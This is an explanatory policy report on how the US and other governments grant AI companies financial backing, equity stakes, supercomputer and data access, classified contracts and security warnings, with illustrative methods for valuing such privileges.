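By November 2025 OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion on data centres and chips over eight years, while its revenue was running at about $20 billion a year. At a Wall Street Journal conference on 5 November, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company hoped for a government "backstop", a guarantee that would help it finance the chips. After an outcry she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said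 there would be no federal bailout for AI because other companies would replace any that failed. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, but had discussed guarantees for American chip factories, which he considered a different matter.

OpenAI's 27 October letter to the White House supports part of that distinction. The company asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers in the AI supply chain, but it also asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. That credit is now 35% of qualifying investment, so a data centre with $10 billion of qualifying costs would earn $3.5 billion. OpenAI could truthfully deny wanting a guarantee for its data centres while asking for a tax break that might be worth more.

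A loan guarantee lowers borrowing costs because the lender no longer has to charge for the risk of default. Suppose a company wants to borrow $10 billion for one year. Safe loans pay 4%, so the lender needs to get back $10.4 billion on average. The company has a 5% chance of failing, in which case the lender recovers $4 billion. If *r* is the interest rate, the lender breaks even when:

0.95 × 10 × (1 + *r*) + 0.05 × 4 = 10.4

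This gives a rate of about 7.4%, or $737 million in interest. With a full government guarantee, the lender is safe and can charge 4%, or $400 million. The company saves $337 million if it survives.

If the company fails, the government owes the lender $10.4 billion less the $4 billion recovered, or $6.4 billion. With a 5% chance of failure, the expected cost is $320 million. If the government charges a $100 million fee, the expected subsidy is $220 million. A $320 million fee would eliminate the expected subsidy on these assumptions, though taxpayers would still bear the risk.

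Under federal budget rules, the budget records roughly this expected cost, not the full amount at risk. A $10 billion guarantee can therefore appear as $220 million, or as nothing. The entry's accuracy depends on officials' estimate of the risk of default, and the industry has little history of repaying large debts. A ledger should show the loan's face value, the official subsidy estimate and the fee. No federal guarantee for OpenAI's data centres has become public.

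### The Intel stake

The largest federal shareholding in this field is in Intel, which designs chips and makes them in its own American factories. On 22 August 2025 Intel announced that the government would pay $8.9 billion for a 9.9% stake, buying 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each. The money came from awards Intel already had: $5.7 billion in unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, and $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military.

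The $8.9 billion should appear in the ledger only once, because adding the original grants to the later "investment" would count the same money twice. Intel must still deliver the Secure Enclave chips, so the government receives both chips and shares for that part of the money. Intel had also received $2.2 billion in earlier grants, and the government gave up its right to reclaim that money or share in the profits. This concession has a value even though it involved no payment.

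Intel's SEC filings from August 2025 show that 274.6 million shares went to the Commerce Department immediately. A third party held the other 158.7 million in escrow until the government made the Secure Enclave payments.

#### Was it a negotiation?

The court records make the deal look less friendly than the announcement did. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes documents that WIRED magazine found in a shareholder lawsuit. According to Intel's notes of a call, David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, told the chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". According to a summary for the directors, Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but warned of consequences he could not predict. He also told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. Earlier that month, Trump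 had called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China.

The shareholder, Richard Paisner, says the board gave in to extortion. He sued in federal court in Delaware on 10 April 2026, according to Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026). Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can improve an offer it does not feel free to refuse. According to the board's minutes, directors found the proposed terms financially unattractive. They approved the deal two days later. Comparing the first draft with the signed agreement would show how much Intel gained by bargaining. The court has set a hearing for 10 December 2026.

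#### What the stake is worth

*The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) gives the value of the government's Intel holding as about $61 billion at the stock's record close on 22 June 2026 and about $24 billion in early November. Even the lower figure is well above $8.9 billion. But the gain is only on paper until the government sells, and selling so many shares could push the price down.

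The government's percentage stake has also changed, because Intel has issued more shares since the deal. Intel (2026) reported 5,044 million shares outstanding in July. If the government still holds all 433.3 million of its shares, it now owns about 8.6% of the company, so multiplying Intel's current market value by the original 9.9% would overstate the value of the holding.

Intel describes the government's stake as passive. The government gets no board seat and no special right to information, and it must vote with Intel's board on most matters. These terms limit the government's direct control, but they also give the directors a large block of votes against any shareholder who wants to replace them.

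Another term lets the government buy about 240 million more shares at $20 each if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry, the business that makes chips for other companies. At the early November price of about $55, that right would be worth roughly $8.4 billion, at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. So although the government is described as a passive owner, it has made it very expensive for Intel to sell control of the foundry. It has a security reason for doing so, since it wants advanced chips made in America by an American company.

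The administration has used the same method elsewhere. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give $2.013 billion in grants to nine companies working on quantum computing, including IBM and GlobalFoundries, in return for shares, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026).

### The 2026 proposals for public shareholdings in AI companies

On 5 June 2026 Trump said that "pieces" of AI companies could go to the American public, who would become partners in them, but he did not say how large the pieces would be. Mueller (2026) reports in *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. The choice matters for accountability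 because a fund under a cabinet secretary would leave a large block of shares with one official, while individual accounts could spread them among millions of families.

OpenAI's proposal is more specific, but reports of it rely on unnamed sources. The Financial Times reported on 2 July that the company had suggested giving the government 5% of its shares. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, values that stake at $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion in March. Under the proposal, other AI developers would give a similar share. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* describes a plan modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would join. A person familiar with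 Anthropic's contacts with the government said the company had not discussed equity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on 18 June that would take far more. According to the published summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, any company with at least $200 million in yearly receipts from AI would pay a one-time tax of 50% of its shares. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have to separate them from the AI business within 90 days. A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The President would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

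*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a statement from the senator's office, promises everyone in America more than $1,000 a year from a 5% dividend. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. But many AI companies pay their shareholders little or nothing, so the fund might have to sell shares to pay the dividend. If it sold 5% of its holding each year and received no new shares, its 50% stake would shrink to about 30% in ten years, and the public would lose many of the votes that are supposed to give it control over the companies.

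None of the three proposals appears to have been adopted by early December 2026. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that a deal with the AI laboratories would probably need an act of Congress, because the laboratories have no CHIPS Act grants to exchange for shares. Mollenkamp's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* (2026) says the Sanders bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. Even after Democrats take over in January, the bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, though Trump has said that on economics he and Sanders "aren't that far apart".

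### Can a government own what it regulates?

The first argument for public shares is that a grant or guarantee leaves taxpayers with the losses if a project fails, while private shareholders keep the profits if it succeeds. Shares give the public part of those profits. They can also capture value that an ordinary profits tax would miss for years, because a company that is losing money usually owes no such tax even if investors value it at hundreds of billions of dollars.

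The objection is that the government would profit from its own decisions about the company. When the Financial Times reported OpenAI's offer, the White House was still deciding when the company could release GPT-5.6 widely. If the government had already owned 5%, and a further delay had cut OpenAI's value by 2%, the public holding would have lost about $850 million. An official who thought the model dangerous would have had to defend that loss as well as the safety judgment. Altman had reportedly first raised the idea in early 2025, so the timing doesn't show that OpenAI was trying to buy a favourable decision.

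The US government already gains from company profits through the 21% federal corporate tax, but owning shares in only one AI company would give it a reason to protect that company from competitors. The tax applies to OpenAI and its rivals alike, so federal tax revenue hardly changes if OpenAI loses $1 billion of profit to an equally taxed competitor. If the government owned shares only in OpenAI, it would lose money from the same shift in profit.

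Taking 5% of every large laboratory would remove most of that bias between them. It would not help a start-up in which the government owned nothing, and it would give the government a reason to avoid strict rules that would lower the value of the whole industry. The Commerce Department already has this conflict of interest, because it holds the Intel shares and, through BIS, decides on export licences for Intel's competitors Nvidia and AMD.

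Government shares in a company may also act as an unwritten guarantee. One person told the Washington Examiner that it is "hard to fail when the government is attached to you". Lenders who believe this will charge less interest, as they did for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The US government did not legally guarantee those companies' debts, but it rescued them in 2008. The Sanders bill would bar using the fund's money to bail out AI companies. A later Congress could still find the money elsewhere, and would be under strong pressure to do so if its voters relied on a yearly AI dividend.

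The severity of the conflict depends on who holds the shares and what they can do with them. A fund with non-voting shares in many companies, run by people who have no part in licences, contracts or model releases, would give officials fewer ways to favour one company, but it would not give the public the control that Sanders wants. His seven-member commission would openly use its votes to block harmful decisions. But it would also have to keep the fund solvent, and stopping a dangerous but profitable model would reduce the fund's value.

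Some critics would have the government tax AI companies instead of owning shares in them. Axios quotes Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, who wrote "JUST. TAX. THEM." It also describes proposals for a tax on tokens, the small units of text that models process. A tax on use would raise money even from companies without profits, and Congress could set one rate for all of them. It would still give the government a financial interest in the industry's growth, but not in any particular company's success.

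## How to trace access to government computers, data and intelligence

Spending databases miss much of what a government can give an AI company. The company may get supercomputer time, unpublished measurements or a warning about a spy for free, with no payment to record. For each arrangement, an investigator therefore needs to find out what the company and the government each receive, which other companies could have had the same access, and whether the company can use what it learns in the products it sells.

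The written agreement often settles the last point. Many of the US government's largest research computers stand in the Department of Energy's national laboratories, which commonly use these agreements:

| Agreement | What it lets a company do | Can the results go into its products? |
|---|---|---|
| User agreement | Run its own calculations on a laboratory machine | Yes. The time is usually free if the company publishes its results, but it pays the full cost if it keeps them private |
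| Cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) | Work with laboratory staff and equipment, without receiving federal cash | Yes. The company can choose an exclusive licence, in an agreed field, to inventions from the joint work |
| Supply contract | Sell or install a product | It depends on the contract's terms on data |
| Memorandum of understanding | State an intention to cooperate | It usually grants nothing until another agreement follows |

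A laboratory can keep some data from a CRADA confidential for up to five years. A researcher who asks early may get only the title, the partner and the licence terms, but those show whether the company can sell the results.

### Who may use the government's supercomputers

Governments used to own the best computers for AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) analyses a dataset of about 500 systems, compiled with the research group Epoch AI. Companies' share of these systems' total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public share fell below 20%. The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of world capacity and ends in early 2025. The private share has probably grown since, because the leading company systems were growing 2.7-fold a year and the public ones 1.9-fold.

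The government's newer machines are large but do not reverse this trend. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced Solstice, a planned machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. Solstice would roughly match Colossus, the xAI system that was the world's most powerful in March 2025. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months. If that pace has continued, the leading system in December 2026 is about five times as powerful as Colossus was in March 2025. One of the largest developers would therefore gain little from a share of Solstice, but a start-up with 500 chips could gain a great deal.

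Companies can apply to use some government computers for their own research. The Energy Department's INCITE programme accepts proposals from industry, awards time on the department's fastest open machines after expert review, and publishes the winning projects and the hours awarded to each. This is the easiest kind of access to check, because a rival can see who won and apply the next year.

The arrangement is different for the machines that the department is building with AMD and Nvidia, because the companies would use them as well as supply them. In October 2025 the department announced a $1 billion partnership with AMD for two computers, Lux and Discovery, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. A department official told Reuters that the government would host the machines, the companies would provide them and pay the capital costs, and both sides would share the computing power.

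How much of this is a state privilege depends on how the hours are split. If the companies keep 30% of the time on a machine with 10,000 chips, they have the equivalent of 3,000 chips running all year. But they also paid for the machine, so the government gives them only the site, the staff and perhaps the electricity. An auditor would need the hosting agreement to find the split, and the usage logs to see whether the companies stayed within it. The same documents would show what Nvidia and its partner Oracle may do with the machines at Argonne.

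The Oak Ridge laboratory publicly requested proposals in 2024 for the system that became Discovery. Lux, the laboratory's other machine, was due to open about six months after its announcement, much faster than an ordinary supercomputer purchase, so the auditor would ask whether any other chip designer had a chance to bid.

OpenAI is a supplier on Venado, a machine with about 2,500 Nvidia chips at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. In January 2025 it agreed to install one of its reasoning models there for scientists at the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network, so the laboratories could use the model on secret work without sending questions to OpenAI's servers. Nothing in the announced terms lets OpenAI train its commercial models on Venado.

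OpenAI may still learn something, because it said that its researchers with security clearances would review uses of the model and advise on safety. They cannot bring classified information back to the company, but a researcher who sees a model repeatedly fail at a kind of physics problem could later write an unclassified test for the same skill. This is plausible, but no public record shows that it has happened.

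### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department's largest scheme for sharing computers and data with companies is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched on 24 November 2025. The White House order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), requires the department to combine its supercomputers, cloud systems, scientific datasets and automated laboratories in a single platform, with computers capable of "large-scale model training". As the legal research group LawAI points out, the order cannot provide new money or legal authority, so a company's rights must come from the agreements and laws that already govern the laboratories.

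Companies joined in two ways. The first group signed memorandums of understanding. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists the signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, AMD and Palantir. Each had either answered a public request for information or already had a related project with the department or its laboratories. Those conditions are easy to meet, and they do not amount to a competition with published scores. Meta, another large AI developer, is not on the December 2025 list, and the announcement does not show whether it applied.

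The department chose the research projects through an open request for applications. It announced nearly 300 winners in July 2026 (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects*, 2026). It added a few more in October, bringing the first-year total to 297 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). There were more than 5,000 proposals, according to an Nvidia blog post summarised in EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026), so fewer than 6% succeeded. A rejected applicant can compare its proposal with the announced projects, but a company left off the partner list cannot make that comparison.

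The best-documented transfers so far have gone from the companies to the government. Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others contributed $2.4 billion of AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission's consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The credits may cost the companies much less than their face value, particularly if the machines would otherwise sit idle. The donations also introduce thousands of scientists to the companies' products. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it wanted more researchers to be able to use its models, according to FedScoop. Like the one-dollar offers to federal agencies, the donations may lead to later sales.

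The consortium has working groups on subjects such as high-performance computing and robotics, where companies and universities plan joint work with the department. A company in a group may hear about a new project months before a competitor, or help describe the problem in a way that suits its own product. The department promised that anything produced for the mission would be "architecture-agnostic", meaning it should not depend on one company's chips or design. Someone could test that promise by trying to run a finished Genesis model on a rival's hardware.

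The Department of Energy says the consortium is administered by TechWerx, an intermediary run by the non-profit institute RTI International. TechWerx's internal files may fall outside the federal freedom-of-information law, which covers agency records, but a requester can ask the department for the agreements, attendance lists and reports that TechWerx sent it.

The order's main accountability measure is a yearly report on the platform, including its partnerships and any commercial products. The first was due by 24 November 2026. The report goes to the President through two White House offices, and the order doesn't require anyone to publish it or give it to Congress. A committee that wants to know which companies benefited could start by asking for the report, and could also ask what other work the mission displaced. The mission's director, Darío Gil, disputes reports that his office diverted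 research funds to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

### Scientific and government data

The White House calls the federal government's scientific datasets the world's largest such collection. Many are already public, so access to them gives no company an advantage. The valuable ones are restricted and include results from weapons research, measurements another company supplied in confidence, and unpublished records of failed experiments. A model trained on those failures could help a materials company avoid repeating them.

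The White House order requires policies on ownership, trade secrets and commercialisation, as well as uniform rules for outsiders who use the data. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, lists the same duties. The hardest choice is what happens to a model after a company trains it on restricted data, and the order leaves that to those policies.

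Suppose a laboratory lends a developer 200,000 unpublished battery tests for a year, and the developer deletes the files on time. A model trained on those files can still use much of what they contained to predict which batteries will fail. The company could sell those predictions if the agreement covers only the files, but an agreement that covers "derived models" could forbid the sale, require a fee, or oblige the company to give other researchers the same model. No case of a company selling a model trained on restricted Genesis data has come to light.

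Agencies also hand over data when employees use a commercial AI tool. Under an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, agency contracts must bar suppliers from training public or commercial models on non-public agency data without the agency's explicit consent. An auditor can check whether each contract includes the ban and whether an official consented to an exception. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, so for those the auditor has to read each contract to see what it allows.

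### Classified networks and classified tests

A company that works on a classified network has an advantage that is easy to document and hard for rivals to copy quickly, because they would need cleared staff, approved buildings and a system that the government has accredited for secret data. In November 2024 Anthropic's Claude models became available to US intelligence and defence agencies through Palantir, on an Amazon system accredited up to the Secret level. OpenAI announced its own agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks in February 2026. By then, an agency that had built its work around Claude had a reason to keep using it, even if OpenAI's model was better.

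The government gets tools it could not easily build. It also takes on some risk, because a supplier can withdraw, fail or fall out with officials, as the Pentagon's break with Anthropic showed. A second accredited supplier reduces that risk and weakens the first one's advantage, so the date of each company's accreditation is worth recording.

Knowledge from classified work has entered a commercial product in at least one case. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, to build a filter for dangerous questions about those weapons. The agency supplied a list of warning signs, which Anthropic used to write artificial conversations and train the filter. In August 2025 the company reported 96% accuracy in early tests and said it was already using the filter on Claude's traffic. The work gave Claude's users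 and the public some protection, and it gave Anthropic a safety feature that its rivals could not have built alone, because they did not know which details worried the weapons experts. Anthropic said it would share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which would reduce its advantage only over the forum's members.

Unclassified government testing can also improve a product. In 2025 CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI tool that carries out tasks on a computer. Combined, the flaws could have let an attacker control the systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The company had received expert security work from the government, which made its customers safer. The fair comparison is with a smaller developer that asked CAISI for the same test. CAISI's log of requests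 and refusals would show whether any did.

CAISI may not hold the classified results. When the Commerce Department gave the centre its present name in June 2025, it told CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations and to coordinate with defence, energy and intelligence agencies. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA has a larger part in testing than the public record suggests. It says the agency examines and sometimes slows unreleased models, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but also calls it smart and proactive.

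If his account is right, a developer that knows why the NSA objected to its last model gains the same kind of head start as the companies that saw the secret review framework early.

Claims about classified tests need particular care because outsiders cannot check them. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Anthropic's Mythos model had, within hours, broken into "almost all" of the classified systems the agency tried it on. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* notes that no agency has publicly confirmed this. If it is true, the NSA learned where its systems were weak, and Anthropic gained striking publicity. It is not known whether Anthropic also received the detailed results, which would be far more useful to its engineers.

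### Threat warnings from intelligence agencies

On 8 December 2026, the NSA said it was working with AI companies because foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting their models, research, and people", according to *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026). The agency did not name the companies or explain what it gives them.

Eligibility for such help can depend on holding a contract. The NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center offers free threat intelligence and security services to companies that have a Defense Department contract or access to the department's non-public information. A developer with a small Pentagon contract may therefore receive protection worth more than the contract, while a start-up with equally valuable model weights but no contract may get less help.

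Some government warnings are public. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that in June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) publicly told business leaders that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems might be only months away. In September the US government published an advisory about Chinese AI companies copying American models through distillation.

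Agencies have a good reason to keep other warnings private. If the NSA learns from an intercepted message that a spy has applied for a job at Google, publishing the warning would alert the spy and might expose the source. Google is also the only company that needs it. By contrast, a warning about a method of stealing model weights would help every developer. If one company got that warning in March and the rest got it in September, an inspector general could ask what justified the six-month delay. The inspector would need the intelligence report, the date of each briefing and the agency's reasons for choosing who attended.

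### The cryptography pause of late 2026

Cryptography protects bank payments, private messages and government secrets with mathematical problems that are meant to be too hard to solve. In 2026 AI models became good enough at mathematics to find weaknesses in some of these systems. The public account of what followed comes partly from officials and companies and partly from unnamed people:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Standing |
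|---|---|---|
| From the summer | Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google tell the NSA and CAISI that they are progressing faster than expected | Reported |
| October | Anthropic puts its AI cryptography research on hold | Reported |
| November | Google's research comes to a near standstill | Reported |
| 2 December | The NSA calls for an immediate move to stronger encryption | Official |
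| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI issue a joint statement | Company statement |
| 8 December | The NSA denies slowing down technology | Official |

The New York Times reported on 3 December that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their research at the NSA's request. Three days later Reuters reported that Google had done the same, in a story that Geo News ran as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). VandeHei also reports a request but says it is unclear whether all the companies complied.

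The joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), does not mention a pause. It says researchers at both companies separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, promptly told the government, and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the government's new standards for resisting quantum computers. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards against their models' use in new attacks. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, which suggests they did not fully agree with the NSA.

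The NSA did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography work, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026). Its reply that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", quoted in The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), was about technology in general. A written request, if one exists, would show what the NSA asked for and whether it mentioned any consequence for refusing.

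#### What each side gained

The documented benefit to Anthropic and OpenAI is that they had a say in when the announcement was made. They also knew about the weaknesses before other companies did, though from their own research. Both now plan to move their systems to stronger encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. They may have started before 2 December, when everyone else heard the warning, but the statement gives no start date and withholds the exact dates of the discoveries.

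The announcement caused a sharp fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography. Anyone who knew the date in advance could also have profited by betting on that fall. There is no evidence that anyone did, but a careful agency would have kept a list of the people who knew and barred them from trading.

Companies and governments both commonly share findings early. For some earlier cryptography research, Anthropic sent advance copies to the US government and to "industry partners". It also told the designers of one scheme, HAWK, about its attack, because they needed to know, and coordinated the public release with them. Whether the industry partners should have received advance copies depends on who they were and whether their competitors faced the same risk.

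The government gained several months' notice and, if the reports are right, influence over research it did not pay for. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it might want to keep secret a weakness that the public needs to fix. An interagency body already weighs such conflicts over flaws in software and hardware, under rules the White House published in 2017. A congressional committee could ask whether the new weaknesses went through that process.

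#### Who would gain from a permanent rule

The NSA is considering security clearances for sensitive AI cryptography work, limits on what commercial users can do, and a "first look" by the agency at significant findings, according to the Reuters report. Reuters could not determine whether these measures would be binding or who would enforce them.

A clearance requirement would favour companies that already do secret work. In the United States, an agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor a person's clearance, so a start-up or university group without a government relationship could be shut out of the research, however well it guarded its computers. AI companies would have to seek exemptions for their foreign experts or leave them out. One of Reuters' sources said that some cryptographers might lose access to their own work.

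The pause also sets back the companies that accepted it. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If so, the pause could use up about two-thirds of the American lead in this field, though the 90-day figure is for models in general and may not hold for cryptography. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, argues that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", so foreign companies will do the research anyway.

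OpenAI's Sam Altman called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said officials were right to decide who sees the results and when. His view is more convincing when applied to a specific working attack than to a whole field of mathematics. Keeping an attack secret for a few months gives banks and hospitals time to replace the weak system, while stopping the research may leave them unaware of the weakness.

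### How other countries allocate access

Foreign schemes provide a useful comparison because several of them publish their selection methods:

| Scheme | How the government chooses | What winners receive | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK agreements with AI companies | Direct talks | Cooperation with government, without a promised contract | The text of the memorandums |
| UK public research computers | Calls for proposals | Free computer time | Calls, and larger subsidies to companies |
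| EU AI factories | Applications, with fuller review of large requests | Computer time and technical help | Access rules and calls |
| South Korea's model contest | Scored rounds with eliminations | Chips, data and official recognition | Criteria, results and some reasons |

#### The United Kingdom

The British government signed memorandums with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July, and announced a partnership with Google DeepMind in December. It did not hold a competition for these partnerships. OpenAI agreed to explore investment in British data centres and to share more technical information with the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body. Google DeepMind promised British scientists priority access to some of its research tools. The OpenAI memorandum is not legally binding and does not commit the government to buy anything.

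The campaign group Foxglove called the OpenAI memorandum vague and warned that government data would be very valuable to the company. The memorandum does not transfer any data, so the concern is about later agreements. A researcher should look for data-sharing contracts with the departments that hold the records, such as the health service, because a published memorandum can give the impression that everything has been disclosed.

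Access to Britain's public research computers is more competitive. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. The government allocates time on it and on other machines mainly through calls for proposals, some open to companies. Free time can count as a subsidy under British law, and public bodies generally have to enter subsidies above £100,000 in a public database. Journalists can therefore search for a named company and an amount, which they cannot do for the US partnerships at Oak Ridge.

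#### The European Union

An AI factory is a supercomputing centre with staff who help companies and researchers build AI models. By October 2025 the EU had chosen 19. Start-ups and small companies can apply for free computing time. Small requests get a quick check, and large ones get a fuller evaluation. The scheme suits a company that needs a few hundred chips for a month, but a shared research machine cannot replace the large private clusters that leading developers use to train their models.

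The planned gigafactories are meant to fill that gap, with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Private consortiums would build them with some public money. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in 2025, covering 60 possible sites in 16 countries. Being chosen to build one could be a much larger privilege than a grant of time at an AI factory, because the winner will control prices and customer access for years. The useful documents will be the award criteria and the terms on which competing AI developers may rent the chips. If a consortium includes a developer, those terms should also show whether that developer can put its own work first.

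#### South Korea

South Korea openly chooses which AI companies to support, but makes them keep competing for that support. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams from 15 applicants to build national AI models: Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. The teams could receive government-funded chips and data, and the ministry planned to eliminate teams at regular reviews until two remained.

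At the first review, in January 2026, benchmark tests counted for 40 points, experts' judgments for 35 and users' ratings for 25. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced. NC AI had the lowest score and lost its place. Naver lost its place too, because the ministry found that its model relied too much on a component from the Chinese company Alibaba. The ministry then opened an extra place, which went to the start-up Motif Technologies.

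Because the ministry published its reasons, Naver and outside engineers could dispute its definition of an original model. Many good AI products reuse open components, so a strict definition can eliminate a strong engineering team. Regular reviews also prevent an early winner from keeping its chips automatically. But a team that faces elimination every few months may train its model for the contest's tests instead of its customers' needs, and it has little freedom to criticise the ministry that scores it.

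## How to estimate what a privilege is worth

A privilege is worth the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so an estimate has to assume it. This assumption, called the counterfactual, often affects the estimate more than the arithmetic does.

American owners can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, and the value of that exemption depends on what rule would otherwise apply. If everyone would otherwise need a licence, the exemption saves an American cloud company several months. If no one would need one, the company would have had its chips just as soon without the exemption, and it gains only because its local rivals must wait. Anyone estimating the value should state which alternative they assume and, where possible, give the answer under both.

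The next step is to measure the difference in whichever of these units suits the case:

- Time: how many months before its rivals did the company get the chips, the model or the warning?
- Compute: how much more computing power did it have during those months?
- Cost: how much less did it pay for money, electricity or hardware?
- Customers: how many did it sign up that would otherwise have gone elsewhere or waited?

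Converting the answer into dollars should come last, because it needs the most guesswork. The dollar value also depends on whether rivals can catch up. A rival that waits six months for one order catches up when the chips arrive, but a rival that waits an extra six months for every order stays behind for as long as the rule lasts.

All the calculations below are illustrative. They show the method and do not estimate what any real company gained.

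### Delayed chips

Suppose two data-centre operators expand at the same rate, but all of one operator's chips arrive six months late. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the doubling time of new global AI computing capacity at nine months. If both operators grow that fast, the delayed one always has the capacity that its rival had six months earlier:

2^(−6/9) ≈ 0.63

The delayed operator has about 63% of its rival's capacity. That percentage stays the same while the delay lasts, but the shortfall in chips grows. When the rival has 20,000 chips, the delayed operator has about 12,600, a shortfall of 7,400. Nine months later, the rival has 40,000 and the delayed operator about 25,200, so the shortfall has doubled to 14,800.

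The nine-month figure describes chips sold each quarter across the world, so it may not fit a particular company. The answer is different if you use the growth of total capacity, the record for a single site in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, or Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's growth in 2024 and 2025.

| What is growing | Rate | Share left to a buyer six months behind (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
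| New capacity sold each quarter | Doubles every 9 months | 63% |
| Total capacity | 2.6-fold in a year | 62% |
| Largest single data centre | Doubles every 7 months | 55% |
| OpenAI's computing power | About fourfold a year | 50% |

The same delay therefore hurts a leading developer more than an average buyer. A company trying to keep pace with OpenAI would fall to half of OpenAI's capacity.

Rental prices can be used to estimate what a late chip order costs the buyer. In late November 2026, renting an Nvidia B300 chip cost $7.19 an hour, according to an index cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Renting 5,000 of them for six months (4,380 hours) would cost about $157 million. If owning and running the late chips would have cost $90 million over the same months, the delay would cost the buyer about $67 million.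 This estimate works only if the buyer is free to rent. A company that can neither buy nor rent may lose much more.

### Early access to a model

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, measures a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Thirty days is 0.99 of a month, so a 30-day lead is worth:

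2^(0.99/3.6) ≈ 1.2

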